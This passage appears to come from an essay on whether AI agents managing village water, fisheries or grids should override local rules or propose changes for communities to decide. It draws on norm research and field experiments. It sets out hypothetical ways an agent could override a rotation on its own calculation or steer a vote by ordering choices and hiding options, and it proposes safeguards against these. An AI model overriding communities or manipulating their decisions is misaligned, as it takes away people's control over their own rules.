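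Deciding for oneself has value whether or not it helps coordination. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than have an expert choose a better one, but few feel that way about the dose of a medicine. Water management involves both kinds of decision. Deciding how long to flush silt from a channel is like choosing the dose. Whether a poor household should lose a turn so that the village harvests more is a question about what neighbours owe each other, and farmers could reasonably want to settle it themselves, even if they settle it badly.

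*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test, the normal justification thesis, does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. If these critics are right, a rotation that the farmers voted for may be binding because of how they chose it, regardless of its effect on the harvest. This is probably a firmer basis for the legitimacy argument than Raz's test, but it covers fewer rules, since it does not support a rotation that three head-end families imposed on everyone else.

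### What shared enforcement supports

Users enforce most local rules themselves, which is something of a burden. The argument from stability assumes that they are more willing to do this when they expect others to do the same, and that doubts about one rule spread to other rules. If so, an agent that skips an irrigation turn, even for a good reason, might weaken the custom of cleaning the canal each spring.

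In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell set out a theory of how communities enforce rules. For most of history there were no police, so ordinary people had to deter breaches by mocking offenders or refusing to deal with them. This works only if people punish the same things, which requires one shared source for deciding what counts as a breach. In a small band, that source can be group discussion, while larger groups tend to need elders, a court or a legislature. An agent that acts on its own calculation of total welfare introduces a second source, so neighbours may stop punishing the same things.

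If enforcement depends on what people believe about each other, rules that achieve nothing directly may still be useful. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if obeying it does not directly benefit somebody else, and "important" if it does. Their main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine hunting trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They keep the arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. The one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

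In one model, members of a group meet in random pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander, and a third party may break a rule. Some members always punish breaches when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses, but everyone still learns whether the bystander punishes. Signalling that they are punishers slightly reduces punishers' payoff. Anyone can leave for a payoff of zero, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, and nobody knows the true share.

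Silly rules help members learn more quickly how many of the group are punishers. Suppose a member believes that 60% are punishers but is very unsure, as if they had seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. One encounter with a non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, which might be enough to make the member leave. If silly rules add nine encounters for every one that involves an important rule, the member sees ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise take to see one. If six of them punish, the estimate is 7.2/12, which is still 60%.

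Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. In one setting, 60% of members were punishers, but members were unsure of each other. When nine in ten meetings involved a silly rule, about three-quarters of these groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members, even when they survived. When only 40% were punishers, members did better to leave, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster. But when members were already confident about each other, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often the more signalling reduced members' payoffs. A village that has shared a canal peacefully for a century may have that confidence, at least until a newcomer takes over the gates.

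Köster and colleagues found that a community's rules also help by giving agents practice at enforcement. In their computer game, eight learning agents at a time gather berries worth 4 points each. The berries come in 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. An agent that eats a poisonous berry gets only 1 point for each further berry, starting 100 steps later. The delay makes it very hard to work out which berry caused the loss. In some versions, eating the poisonous colour is taboo, and an agent that does so is marked by appearing in a different colour to the others. An agent that punishes a marked agent earns 15 points, and the offender loses 35. An agent that punishes an unmarked one loses 20 points, and the victim loses 35. A further version also makes a harmless berry taboo.

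The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. They did better with one taboo, and better still when a silly taboo was added. A later manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), explains why. Learning to avoid a particular berry helps only with that berry, but the skill of spotting and punishing offenders carries over from one taboo to another. The silly taboo gives the agents more practice at enforcement, so they enforce the useful taboo better, which makes it easier to learn.

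The gain was limited, however. Punishing a marked agent lowers the group's total reward by 20 points, even if the berry was harmless, and punishing an unmarked one lowers it by 55. In the 2020 results, the extra taboo raised the total only in the middle of training. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) presents the published finding as surprising and dependent on modelling enforcement as a skill. The game also differs from a fishery because the berries were so plentiful that nobody competed for them, and because the researchers supplied the taboos.

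Farmers benefit directly when others keep to a water rotation, so it isn't a silly rule. These studies apply better to the customs around it. Suppose the village keeps its gates shut on a feast day. A maximising agent would count that as a day of lost irrigation, but it may also give the farmers an easy yearly check on whether neighbours still respect the common rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of AI agents that ignore silly rules would deprive people of that information, and leave the question open. When obeying every rule would mean giving up a great deal, they think an AI system should give priority to the important rules and compromise on the silly ones. In a severe drought, that could mean opening the gates on the feast day while leaving the rotation as it is.

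### One optimiser in many villages

The argument from diversity applies when many communities use the same software. Its premises are that any optimiser makes mistakes, that copies of it make the same mistakes, and that many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread over time.

Suppose that 100 villages each have a 10% chance in any year of a serious error in sharing water. If each village follows its own rules and the errors are independent, about ten villages fail each year, and the others can lend them grain. The chance that more than 20 fail in a year is below one in a thousand. If all 100 use one optimiser with the same 10% chance of a serious error, the average is still ten failures a year, but every village fails together in about one year in ten. In that year, no village has a harvest to share or a working rule for the others to copy.

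Ostrom looked for rules common to long-lived irrigation systems and fisheries and found none, which adds some support for following local rules. A single allocation formula would have to work in places where very different rules have lasted.

The example exaggerates the contrast. Neighbouring villages suffer the same droughts, so their failures are not really independent, and software that uses local data will not make identical mistakes everywhere. Engineers can also correct an error in shared software once for everybody. More importantly, the argument is a reason not to install one system in a hundred villages, but it has little bearing on whether an agent in a single village should skip a turn, so a developer or a ministry has more reason to heed it than a village does.

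### AI research on following norms

Research on how AI agents should behave in human groups makes similar arguments. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper centres on normative competence, the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. It questions whether developers can load every community's norms into a system beforehand, because norms change and their wording leaves gaps. In *Alignment is social*, a talk from August 2025, Hadfield compares this ability to that of a person in an unfamiliar community who could work out its norms by watching how people behave.

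A competent agent could still cheat when nobody was looking, so the paper adds normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's rules even where a breach would probably go unpunished. The proposed measure, "sanction regret", counts how many more punishable actions an agent takes than it would if it followed the community's settled pattern. An agent that ran the wheat farmer's gate for ten extra minutes at night might score well on competence because it avoided punishment, but it would score badly on sanction regret, which counts the breach whether or not anyone noticed. In line with the legitimacy argument, the paper also sets a minimum requirement that AI agents should not displace people's power to determine the norms of their own communities.

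Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that a society has one deep objective for an AI system to discover. They think societies hold together despite lasting disagreement because they have ways to resolve conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. Aiming for a single objective may therefore mean imposing one group's values on others. Its successor, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), models people as asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one, instead of ranking outcomes. An agent designed this way would ask what a water distributor in this village does in a dry week. But the theory describes how norms work and doesn't show that they deserve obedience. The 2024 paper acknowledges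 that norms can also stabilise bad behaviour.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, worry that agents that don't understand norms will strain and eventually break the ones people maintain. They trace part of the problem to how AI systems represent what people want. A ranking of preferences records that the millet farmer wants the Tuesday turn, but not whether the reason is habit, need or a promise to a neighbour. An agent given a written list of principles may have to guess how they fit together. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured representations that connect a norm to its justification and to the community's actual practice.

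Such a model would not make an agent obey every rule to the letter. One of their examples is an AI moderator that enforces a ban on slurs and removes members of a minority who are reclaiming a slur. To avoid that mistake, the moderator would have to know what the ban is for. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, so it is better evidence of what a rule-following agent would need than of what current agents can do.

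### Old rules and disputed rules

All four arguments tend to favour whatever rule is already in place. An agent in Mula could have used them to defend the water auction in 1965 and, two years later, the quota that had replaced it. An agent could also use them to defend a rule that shuts out poorer users.

Obedience also does not show that people approve of a rule. As *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out, people often observe norms they do not endorse, or unknowingly accept ones that do not fit their wants or needs. Every farmer in the village might privately prefer another rotation and assume the rest are content with the current one. A robot or a water agent that learned only from behaviour would miss this, and its compliance would make the rule seem even more widely accepted.

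Defenders of local rules can reply that the legitimacy argument protects the farmers' power to change the rotation at least as much as the rotation itself. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell make a similar point about stability. A group with a recognised body for making rules can change one rule without unsettling the rest, as countries did when they began to require seat belts. This reply works where the spring meeting functions, but the status quo objection still holds if the meeting never takes place or if the families who gain from the old rule control it.

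Another reply gives the agent more latitude in applying the rule. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests treating some rules as stored results of bargaining, which an AI system can reopen when circumstances change. For example, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may no longer apply once the emergency is over. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, similarly says that rules are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement can adapt.

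This latitude is useful when a rule has plainly lost its purpose, for instance if a turn to take water belongs to a field that is now a car park. The dry week is a harder case. An agent that imagined what the farmers would agree to might conclude that they would give the water to the wheat and compensate the millet farmer. But there would be no actual agreement, and the millet farmer would not be compensated. When the farmers are close enough to ask, the agent has little excuse for guessing what they would agree to.

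The other main objection is that a community may not have a single rule. Farmers at the head of a canal may say that an unused turn passes to the next farm down, while those at the tail say it goes to the driest farm. Both groups may be sincere. An agent that learns by observation will see mostly what the farmers at the head do, because they take water first.

Recent tests suggest that language models are poor at separating a rule from the habits around it. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer agent in a group of agents discussing difficult exam questions. The group enforced an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and answered "No response." if the newcomer broke it. The newcomer had to learn the rule by watching and taking part. It mostly failed when it had only a memory of past discussions, even when it ran on a version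 of Claude Sonnet. A component designed to infer norms improved the results considerably, though they varied by type of rule and model.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the group harmless quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also tended to copy the most quirks. In one case the rule required only one symbol, but the agent's written summary also listed a second symbol and two irrelevant words as requirements. The researchers next limited replies to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet first. Children copy less when copying is burdensome, but most of the agents did not become more selective. The performance of Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the tested models at inferring norms, fell by more than half on both the rule and the exam questions.

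The test used invented rules in a text-only setting, with a small model as the newcomer, and more capable systems may do better. The newcomer also had to infer the rule from silence, whereas an agent in a village could ask. Still, if two influential farmers on a canal habitually run over their turns and nobody objects, an agent might mistake their overrun for the village's rule and start enforcing it against everyone else.

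Asking works only if somebody can give an answer that the others accept. According to Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, a group develops such an authority when informal discussion no longer settles what counts as a breach. For AI agents, they propose democratically chosen bodies that would publish a community's standards and answer an agent's questions about unclear cases, if necessary by referring them to a jury. A village could use something simpler, such as an elected water master whom the agent contacts when the roster is unclear. If nobody has that role, an agent that must send the unused turn somewhere has to take sides.

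## The case for proposing changes and letting the community decide

An agent can follow the rotation and still report the losses the rule causes. In the dry week it would send the water to the millet farmer, as the rule requires, and note that the village lost about a tonne and a half of grain as a result. At the spring meeting it would present that figure and propose an amendment, and the farmers would vote. The agent would then follow whichever rule they chose.

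In McGinnis's terms, the agent obeys the operational rules and uses the collective-choice rules to try to change them. It shares the maximiser's view that a wasteful rule is worth changing and the rule-follower's view that the farmers should be the ones to change it. If two such weeks occur every year and the village takes three years to agree on an amendment, it loses nine tonnes of grain in the meantime. Anyone who defends this position has to hold either that the farmers' right to decide justifies that loss or that an override would eventually do more harm.

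### Revising a rule without enacting the revision

Contractualism, the view that people should live by rules they could justify to each other, offers one argument for letting agents propose changes and the community decide. An agent can comply with such rules in roughly three ways. It can apply only their literal wording, also fill in what everyone takes for granted, or ask what a rule is for and notice when it no longer serves that purpose. The third way is the most useful, but an agent that acted on its own view of a rule's purpose would be overriding the rule. Contractualists can avoid this by letting the agent reason about the rule with the people who live under it, while allowing only those people to adopt a new one.

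An agent that is unsure what the farmers want already has a reason to ask them. But that reason weakens as the agent grows more confident, and an agent that is confident but wrong most needs checking. So the position also needs a standing requirement that the farmers consent before the agent acts on a new rule, however sure it is of their answer.

The farmers must then decide how much agreement counts as consent. A bare majority could vote to take everyone else's water, while a requirement of unanimity would let one farmer block any change. Compensation eases this problem. Suppose an amendment would give five wheat farms 2 tonnes more each and leave the other 15 farms with 0.3 tonnes less each. The village would gain 5.5 tonnes, but the vote would fail by 15 to 5. If the wheat farms promised 0.4 tonnes to each of the others, they would still keep 0.8 tonnes each, and all 20 farms would have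 a reason to vote yes. An agent that knows who loses and by how much can include the compensation in its proposal.

### Agents that bargain

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took little money or effort, people whose activities harm each other could settle their disputes privately. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier (2025), who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could make such bargaining practical. Krier imagines that everyone has an agent that can negotiate with thousands of others in moments, based on what its owner would accept.

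If the village's rules let farmers trade their turns, the two farmers' agents could arrange the sale of the millet farmer's turn in the dry week, instead of waiting for spring, at a price between half a tonne and two tonnes of grain. If the rules don't allow trades, the agent could propose at the spring meeting that they be allowed, and a single vote would cover every future dry week.

Who holds the right at the start affects who ends up richer. Under the rotation, the millet farmer owns the turn and would be paid for it. If the village's rule gave water to the most valuable crop instead, the wheat farmer would get it for nothing and keep it, because the millet farmer would not pay more than half a tonne to get it back. The harvest is the same either way, but the millet farmer is between half a tonne and two tonnes worse off under the second rule. Krier accepts that the starting rights are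 a collective choice that agents cannot make, and would begin with the rights the law already recognises. He also concedes that a poor farmer who urgently needs cash might sell a right cheaply. Mula's farmers had a similar problem when they bid for water.

Some deals need several people to agree, which allows any one of them to hold out for an excessive price. Krier proposes a bargaining club to solve this. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software combines the figures into one offer, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that members then have no reason to inflate their figures, since doing so could only make the deal fail.

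That is true in some cases. Suppose the wheat needs any two of ten available turns. The software could buy the two cheapest and pay both sellers the third-lowest asking price. Neither seller could raise that price by asking for more; they would only risk losing the sale. But suppose the wheat needs three particular turns, whose owners would accept 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 tonnes. A common price acceptable to all three must be at least 0.6 tonnes, or 1.8 in total. The third farmer could raise everyone's payment by asking for 0.66, since the total of 1.98 is still just below the 2 tonnes the wheat farmer stands to gain. The club therefore works best when the turns are interchangeable.

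Krier would also charge habitual hold-outs a percentage of the price they name. At 10%, a farmer who asked 5 tonnes for a turn would owe half a tonne, as much as the millet harvest that the turn protects. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge a farmer who truly does not want to sell. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he proposes equal votes instead of payments, and a village could also use equal votes to decide about its poorest households' water.

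Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the cost of finding partners and making contracts. They also expect new problems, such as congestion and prices that are deliberately hard to compare, and say the net effect on welfare is an open empirical question. On a canal, another difficulty is that farmers plan around the roster. Krier hopes that many rules will adjust continuously as people's preferences change, but acknowledges that constant renegotiation of property rights would destroy the incentive to invest. Farmers could limit the damage by allowing trades only within a single week and changing the roster itself only at the annual vote.

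### What AI developers ask of their models

Published guidance from two large developers leans towards having agents propose changes rather than override rules. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to keep a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour. When a model disagrees with an instruction, it may raise concerns, suggest alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has told them to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. An agent built on either company's models should therefore not skip the millet farmer's turn merely because its calculation favours the wheat.

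But this guidance is mainly about the people who instruct the agent, who may not be the farmers. If a state office runs the gates and orders the agent to maximise the district's harvest, an agent that disagreed would raise its concerns with the office. It would take its proposals to the farmers at the village's spring meeting only if whoever installed it had set it up to do so.

### Irrigation in Nepal

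The idea that outsiders should bring resources and expertise while users make the decisions predates AI agents. In the mid-1980s, a project in the basin of Nepal's Indrawati River offered help to 19 small farmer-run irrigation systems and gave the farmers a large part in deciding how to use it. *From Design Principles to Principles of Design* (Ratajczyk, 2018) follows the project's effects over three decades and describes it as an experiment in participatory planning, design and construction in the country's poorest district. The project aimed to increase food security and strengthen the farmers' ability to govern themselves. Its team made an inventory of systems, chose which ones to assist and arranged for farmers to learn from other farmers before construction began.

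Elinor Ostrom and the political scientist Wai Fung Lam compared the 19 systems before the project, a few years after it and again around the end of the 1990s. Better canals improved the water supply at first, but one round of construction was not enough to sustain the improvement. The systems that kept their gains did so through different combinations of further canal work, written rules, fines, steady leadership and joint maintenance by farmers.

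This is only moderately encouraging for an agent that makes proposals. The project team did not choose the systems at random, and the farmers received money and training as well as a say, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from letting them decide. The later decline in some systems also suggests that keeping a change in force is harder than winning the vote for it. An agent whose amendment passed would need to keep checking whether farmers still enforced it, and to bring the matter back to the meeting if they did not.

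### Monitoring in six countries

Randomised trials of community monitoring, the fourth of Ostrom's design principles, provide better evidence on whether outsiders can introduce a new institution. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials in six countries, covering groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, surface water in China, and forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The researchers randomly assigned 400 communities to receive a monitoring programme and collected data in 347 others for comparison.

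In most places the programme began with a community workshop. Organisers then trained local monitors and paid them to report on the resource for at least a year. They shared the results with residents through leaflets, posters or meetings, and in most countries with the resource's managers too. The researchers measured the effects directly where they could, using data such as the electricity wells used, pollutants in water and forest loss.

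| Country | Resource | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | 60 | 50 |

Slough and colleagues combined the six trials and found that monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased people's satisfaction and knowledge. Purohit, in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a policy brief on the trials, adds that the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. In five countries, at least 80% of the communities did some monitoring in every quarter. Uptake was much lower in Brazil and fell over the year. The partner organisations there had less of a presence on the ground, and some communities could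 not use the monitoring equipment.

People's sense of stewardship, measured by their norms against damaging the resource and their willingness to help protect it, rose in Liberia but fell in Peru. Purohit reports that the researchers attribute the difference to the institutions each place already had.

The trials support the first half of the agent's job, showing people what is happening to their resource. People used less of the resource even though the programme itself imposed no new limits, so an agent that only published good measurements might achieve something before anyone voted. But the monitors were local people, and residents may react differently to figures from a machine. The trials also show that an institution introduced from outside can work in a community for a year, but none of them compared monitoring the community had chosen with monitoring forced on it, so we can't tell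 how much the community's consent contributed.

### A village grid that tried the rule first

Rukubji, a village in Bhutan with about 90 households, draws its electricity from a 40-kilowatt hydroelectric plant. If every household used power at once, each could have about 440 watts. A rice cooker draws 600 to 1,000 watts while cooking, so 40 to 67 cookers would use the whole supply. Before 2011, the voltage dropped at breakfast and dinner nearly every day, which dimmed the lights and left the rice half cooked.

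A team from Humboldt State University in California built a device called the GridShare to spread out this demand. Green and red lights tell a household whether the grid has power to spare. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which funded the work, the prototype also enforced a limit on large appliances when the voltage fell. A household already using one could continue for an hour, but other households had to wait until the voltage had stayed above a set level for 15 minutes.

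In mid-2011, the team installed 90 devices and ran a programme to teach residents how to use them. *Smoothing the Peaks* (Jacobson, Lehman and colleagues) defined a severe brownout as a voltage below 190 volts for more than ten minutes, on a grid meant to run at 230. *Implementing gridshare technology in rural Bhutan* (Harper, 2013) found that severe brownouts occurred on 92% fewer days than in the year before. Residents said in surveys that the grid had become more predictable. When the one-year trial ended, the village met and decided by consensus to keep the devices.

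The study had no comparison village, and the people who built the devices also evaluated them. Still, most of the improvement was probably real, because automatic loggers recorded the voltage and Jacobson and colleagues compared only days when the plant produced similar amounts of power.

Rukubji's residents had lived with the change for a year before they voted on it. A trial like this may suit an AI agent's proposals particularly well, because few farmers can check a crop model but all of them can tell whether a season went better than the last. But people often keep what is already in place, so a trial is fair only if the new rule lapses unless the meeting renews it, and if somebody has agreed beforehand to pay for going back. In Rukubji, the national power company took ownership of the devices after the vote, which may make it harder for the village to reverse its decision later.

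Small trials can also lead to larger changes. In the Velondriake area of Madagascar, fishing villages began by closing octopus grounds for short periods. According to *Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures*, the villages then extended the closures to mangroves, banned destructive fishing methods, set up a governing committee and created six permanent reserves that they enforce themselves. This sequence fits the idea that people who have seen an easy measure bring benefits are more willing to organise a harder one, although it does not prove that the first closures caused the later changes. An agent could reasonably start with an amendment whose benefits would show within a season.

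### When having a say changes little

Supporters of participation often claim that people are more likely to uphold a rule they helped to make. Handberg (2018), in *No sense of ownership in weak participation*, tested this in an experiment in Tanzania, where forest users made harvesting decisions under a scheme that paid them for conservation. Some participants had a choice about the scheme and others had none. The results gave little support to the idea that having a say creates a sense of ownership and so leads people to conserve more.

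Handberg points out that participation in the experiment was weak, and suggests that a sense of ownership may depend on the form participation takes. Evidence from the Brazilian state of Amazonas is consistent with that. *Participatory policies and intrinsic motivation to conserve forest commons* (2022) compared forest dwellers who had been offered a place in a sustainable livelihoods programme with others who had not. The programme involved making decisions, learning skills and exchanging knowledge. In a tree-cutting game with 160 players, participation in the programme made people more cooperative, though the training may explain much of this effect.

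An agent that sends each farmer a message with a yes-or-no button is closer to the Tanzanian experiment than to the Brazilian programme. If the purpose of asking farmers is to get them to uphold the rule, such a vote may achieve very little. They would probably need to discuss the problem, change the proposal and see their changes adopted, all of which takes time. This evidence does less to weaken the legitimacy argument, which is that farmers are entitled to decide even if deciding doesn't make them more careful with water.

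Things other than strong participation can also make people restrain themselves. In an earlier experiment with Tanzanian forest users, Handberg and Angelsen (2015, *Experimental tests of tropical forest conservation measures*) found that community management encouraged restraint as effectively as direct regulation, even though it did not change what anyone earned from cutting trees. This is a reason not to treat the later result as evidence against community decisions in general.

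### An agent that steers the vote

If the agent writes the proposals, does the analysis and answers the farmers' questions, it may in effect make the decision even though the farmers vote. It could mislead them without saying anything false. For example, it might present only the three rotations that suit the head-end farmers, out of fifty that would increase the harvest, or describe the gains precisely and the risks vaguely.

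The agent might not even need to persuade anyone, because it could decide the result by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose three groups of equal size vote honestly on rotations A, B and C. The head-end farmers rank them A, B, C, those in the middle rank them B, C, A, and the tail-end farmers rank them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each time by two groups to one. An agent that favoured C could put A against B first and then put the winner, A, against C. An agent that favoured A could start with B against C and then put the winner, B, against A.

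An agent that also runs the gates could influence the decision in two further ways, even if nobody has bad intentions. It could run the existing rotation carelessly, which would make the alternative look better. And if some rules are easier for it to carry out than others, training that rewards it for compliance might lead it to recommend the easy ones.

Villages can guard against much of this with ordinary procedures. The farmers can set the order of votes themselves and require the agent to publish every option above some threshold, with each farm's expected gain or loss. They can have one system make proposals and a different one run the gates. They can also ask a second agent, preferably built on another company's model, to argue against each proposal, although two models trained on similar data may miss the same problems. Trials also help, because the farmers can compare the agent's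 forecast with an actual harvest.

An agent that only proposes changes is still not neutral, because it shapes the decision by choosing what to put before the meeting. A human engineer or a farmers' leader does the same, though the farmers can usually question that person's motives more easily than a model's. It makes sense to compare the agent with the advisers the village would otherwise have. A proposal has an advantage over an override, because the farmers can refuse it. That advantage shrinks if they come to accept whatever the agent recommends, so it would be worth checking how often they reject its proposals.

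### A stock that may not wait

A village can correct a rotation that wastes some grain this year by changing it next year, but a fish stock may be gone by the time the village has voted. The earlier fishery model gives a rough idea of how much time there is. Under a limit on boats, the catch falls along with the stock, and the fish recover even from a low level. Suppose instead that the village allows a fixed catch of 9.9 tonnes a year, which exactly matches the yearly growth of a 45-tonne stock. If disease then reduces the stock to 20 tonnes, it grows by only 6.4 tonnes a year, and it shrinks further because the village still catches 9.9 tonnes.

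| Years of delay | Stock (tonnes) | Largest catch that would stop the decline (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With one meeting a year, the village would have three chances to act before the fish ran out, but each delay would require a deeper cut. After a milder fall, to 35 tonnes, the stock would last 13 years. An annual vote is therefore fast enough for some collapses but clearly too slow for others. Some real stocks decline within a season, and on Rukubji's grid there were only minutes to act.

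Communities sometimes have an informal way to make decisions alongside the formal one. In western Nepal, villages elect a traditional head called the Badghar, who often settles water disputes faster than the official water users' associations do. Fanaian, KC and Kaini report in *Irrigation management in Nepal* that farmers also tend to trust the Badghar more when water is scarce. Many women there don't know the associations exist, because they often aren't invited to the meetings, but nearly all of them would go to the Badghar for information about water. An agent that sent its proposals only to the association would reach fewer people and wait longer for an answer. To consult the Badghar, the agent would first have to know about him, and it might not learn of him through the association because not every Badghar has a seat there.

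The community can decide in advance how to respond to emergencies that develop too fast for a meeting, so that the agent can act quickly and still follow a rule. Rukubji's devices cut off large appliances automatically, under limits that residents later chose to keep. Some of the irrigation systems that Tang studied give a water distributor special powers in a severe shortage. The fishing village could vote in spring to have the agent halve the permitted catch until the next meeting if a survey finds fewer than 30 tonnes of fish. At 20 tonnes, half the usual catch is 4.95 tonnes, which is less than the stock's growth, so the fish would begin to recover at once.

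An agent with such powers will sometimes act on false alarms. Suppose that a collapse begins in 2% of years and the survey always detects it, but the survey also raises an alarm in 5% of healthy years. About seven alarms in ten would then be false, and the fishers would lose half a year's catch each time. They might accept that loss as a form of insurance, or they might prefer a smaller cut that could be extended only after a second survey. The choice depends on how well they could get through a bad year, which they know better than the agent does.

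The remaining case is an unforeseen emergency in which the agent can't reach anyone with the authority to decide. A defender of this position could allow a narrow exception that lets the agent take a step people can easily undo, such as closing a gate for a few hours, if waiting would cause a loss they could not undo. The agent would have to tell them immediately and reopen the gate if they told it to. The exception would not cover the dry week, because the farmers can be reached and the wheat farmer can recover from losing a tonne and a half of grain, even though the grain itself is gone for good. The exception is risky because the agent itself judges what counts as an emergency, so the farmers would need to review every use of it and be able to withdraw it.

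## Whether rules imposed from outside weaken cooperation

An agent that overrides a village's rule takes a risk, because it doesn't know how people will respond. In the fishery example, the agent could accept a breakdown risk of up to 14%, but it had no evidence of the actual risk. Experiments on crowding out, in which an outside rule or payment weakens people's own restraint, give a rough idea of that risk. These experiments are also relevant to a monitoring agent, because it may enforce a limit that the users did not choose.

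### A firewood game in Colombia

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) describes a game that 112 villagers played in three rural areas of Colombia in the summer of 1998. The game posed a problem the players knew from daily life. In Encino, in the eastern Andes, people gather firewood in the cloud forest and drink nearly untreated river water, whose quality falls as the forest thins.

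The villagers played in 14 groups of eight. In each round, every player had eight months to divide between collecting firewood and working for wages, and chose in private. Firewood brought the player an income, but it also eroded the soil and spoiled the water for all eight. If a player spent x months in the forest and the whole group spent X, the player earned

(4/16,810) × [1372.8 − X²/2 + 97.2x − 1.6x² + 30(8 − x)]² points.

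Inside the brackets, 1372.8 − X²/2 is the quality of the water, 97.2x − 1.6x² is the value of the firewood, and 30(8 − x) is the wage. Squaring and scaling the result turns it into points without changing which choice is best. Each point was worth one peso, and players earned about 7,900 pesos on average, slightly more than a day's minimum wage. They read their payoffs from a printed table and never had to use the formula.

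A selfish player adds months until another month would no longer raise their own payoff, which happens when 67.2 − 3.2x − X = 0. With eight identical players, X is 8x, so the Nash equilibrium is 6 months each. If all eight players add a month, they do eight times as much damage to the water as one player would, so the condition for the group becomes 67.2 − 3.2x − 64x = 0, and the best choice is 1 month each. Everyone then earns 645 points a round, compared with 155 at the equilibrium.

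All the groups began with 8 to 11 rounds in which they could not talk. The researchers then changed the rules without warning. Nine groups could now talk for three minutes between rounds, though they could not make threats or promise each other cash. The other five still could not talk and now faced a government quota of 1 month. After each round somebody rolled a die, and on an even number an inspector checked one of the eight players at random, so each player had a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected. An inspected player who was over the quota lost 100 points for every extra month. The others saw who had been inspected but not what the inspector found.

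Cardenas and colleagues deliberately made enforcement about as weak as the state's is in rural Colombia. Standard theory still predicted an improvement, because the expected fine would lower the equilibrium from 6 months to 5 and so raise a player's expected earnings from 155 points to 268.

### What happened under the quota

| | Last three rounds before the change | First three after | Last three after | All nine after |
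|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota: months per player | 4.13 | 2.60 | 4.13 | 3.40 |
| Quota: points per round | 403 | 537 | 366 | 449 |
| Talk: months per player | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.54 | 3.53 |
| Talk: points per round | 369 | 455 | 470 | 471 |

Before the change, players in both sets of groups spent a little over 4 months in the forest, well below the prediction for selfish players. In the first round under the quota, average use fell below 2 months, but it then climbed past 4 as players learned how rarely breaches were penalised. By the last three rounds, the quota groups earned 366 points, less than the 403 they had earned with no rule. In the groups that could talk, average earnings rose from 370 points over the early rounds to 471 and stayed there.

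The averages combine five quota groups with very different results. The rule almost completely succeeded in one group, which kept cooperating and earned 641 points a round at the end. That is possible only if nearly everyone stuck to 1 month. The rule failed in the other four groups, which must then have averaged about 4.9 months. They earned 296 points, down from 373 before the quota.

Fines also account for part of the loss, because the researchers measured earnings after deducting them. A player who exceeds the quota by 3.13 months loses about 20 points a round to fines on average, roughly half of the fall in earnings from 403 to 366. In the four failing groups, fines account for about 24 of the 77 points lost. The rest must come from spoiled water, so these players gathered more firewood than before, even though the fine had made it less profitable.

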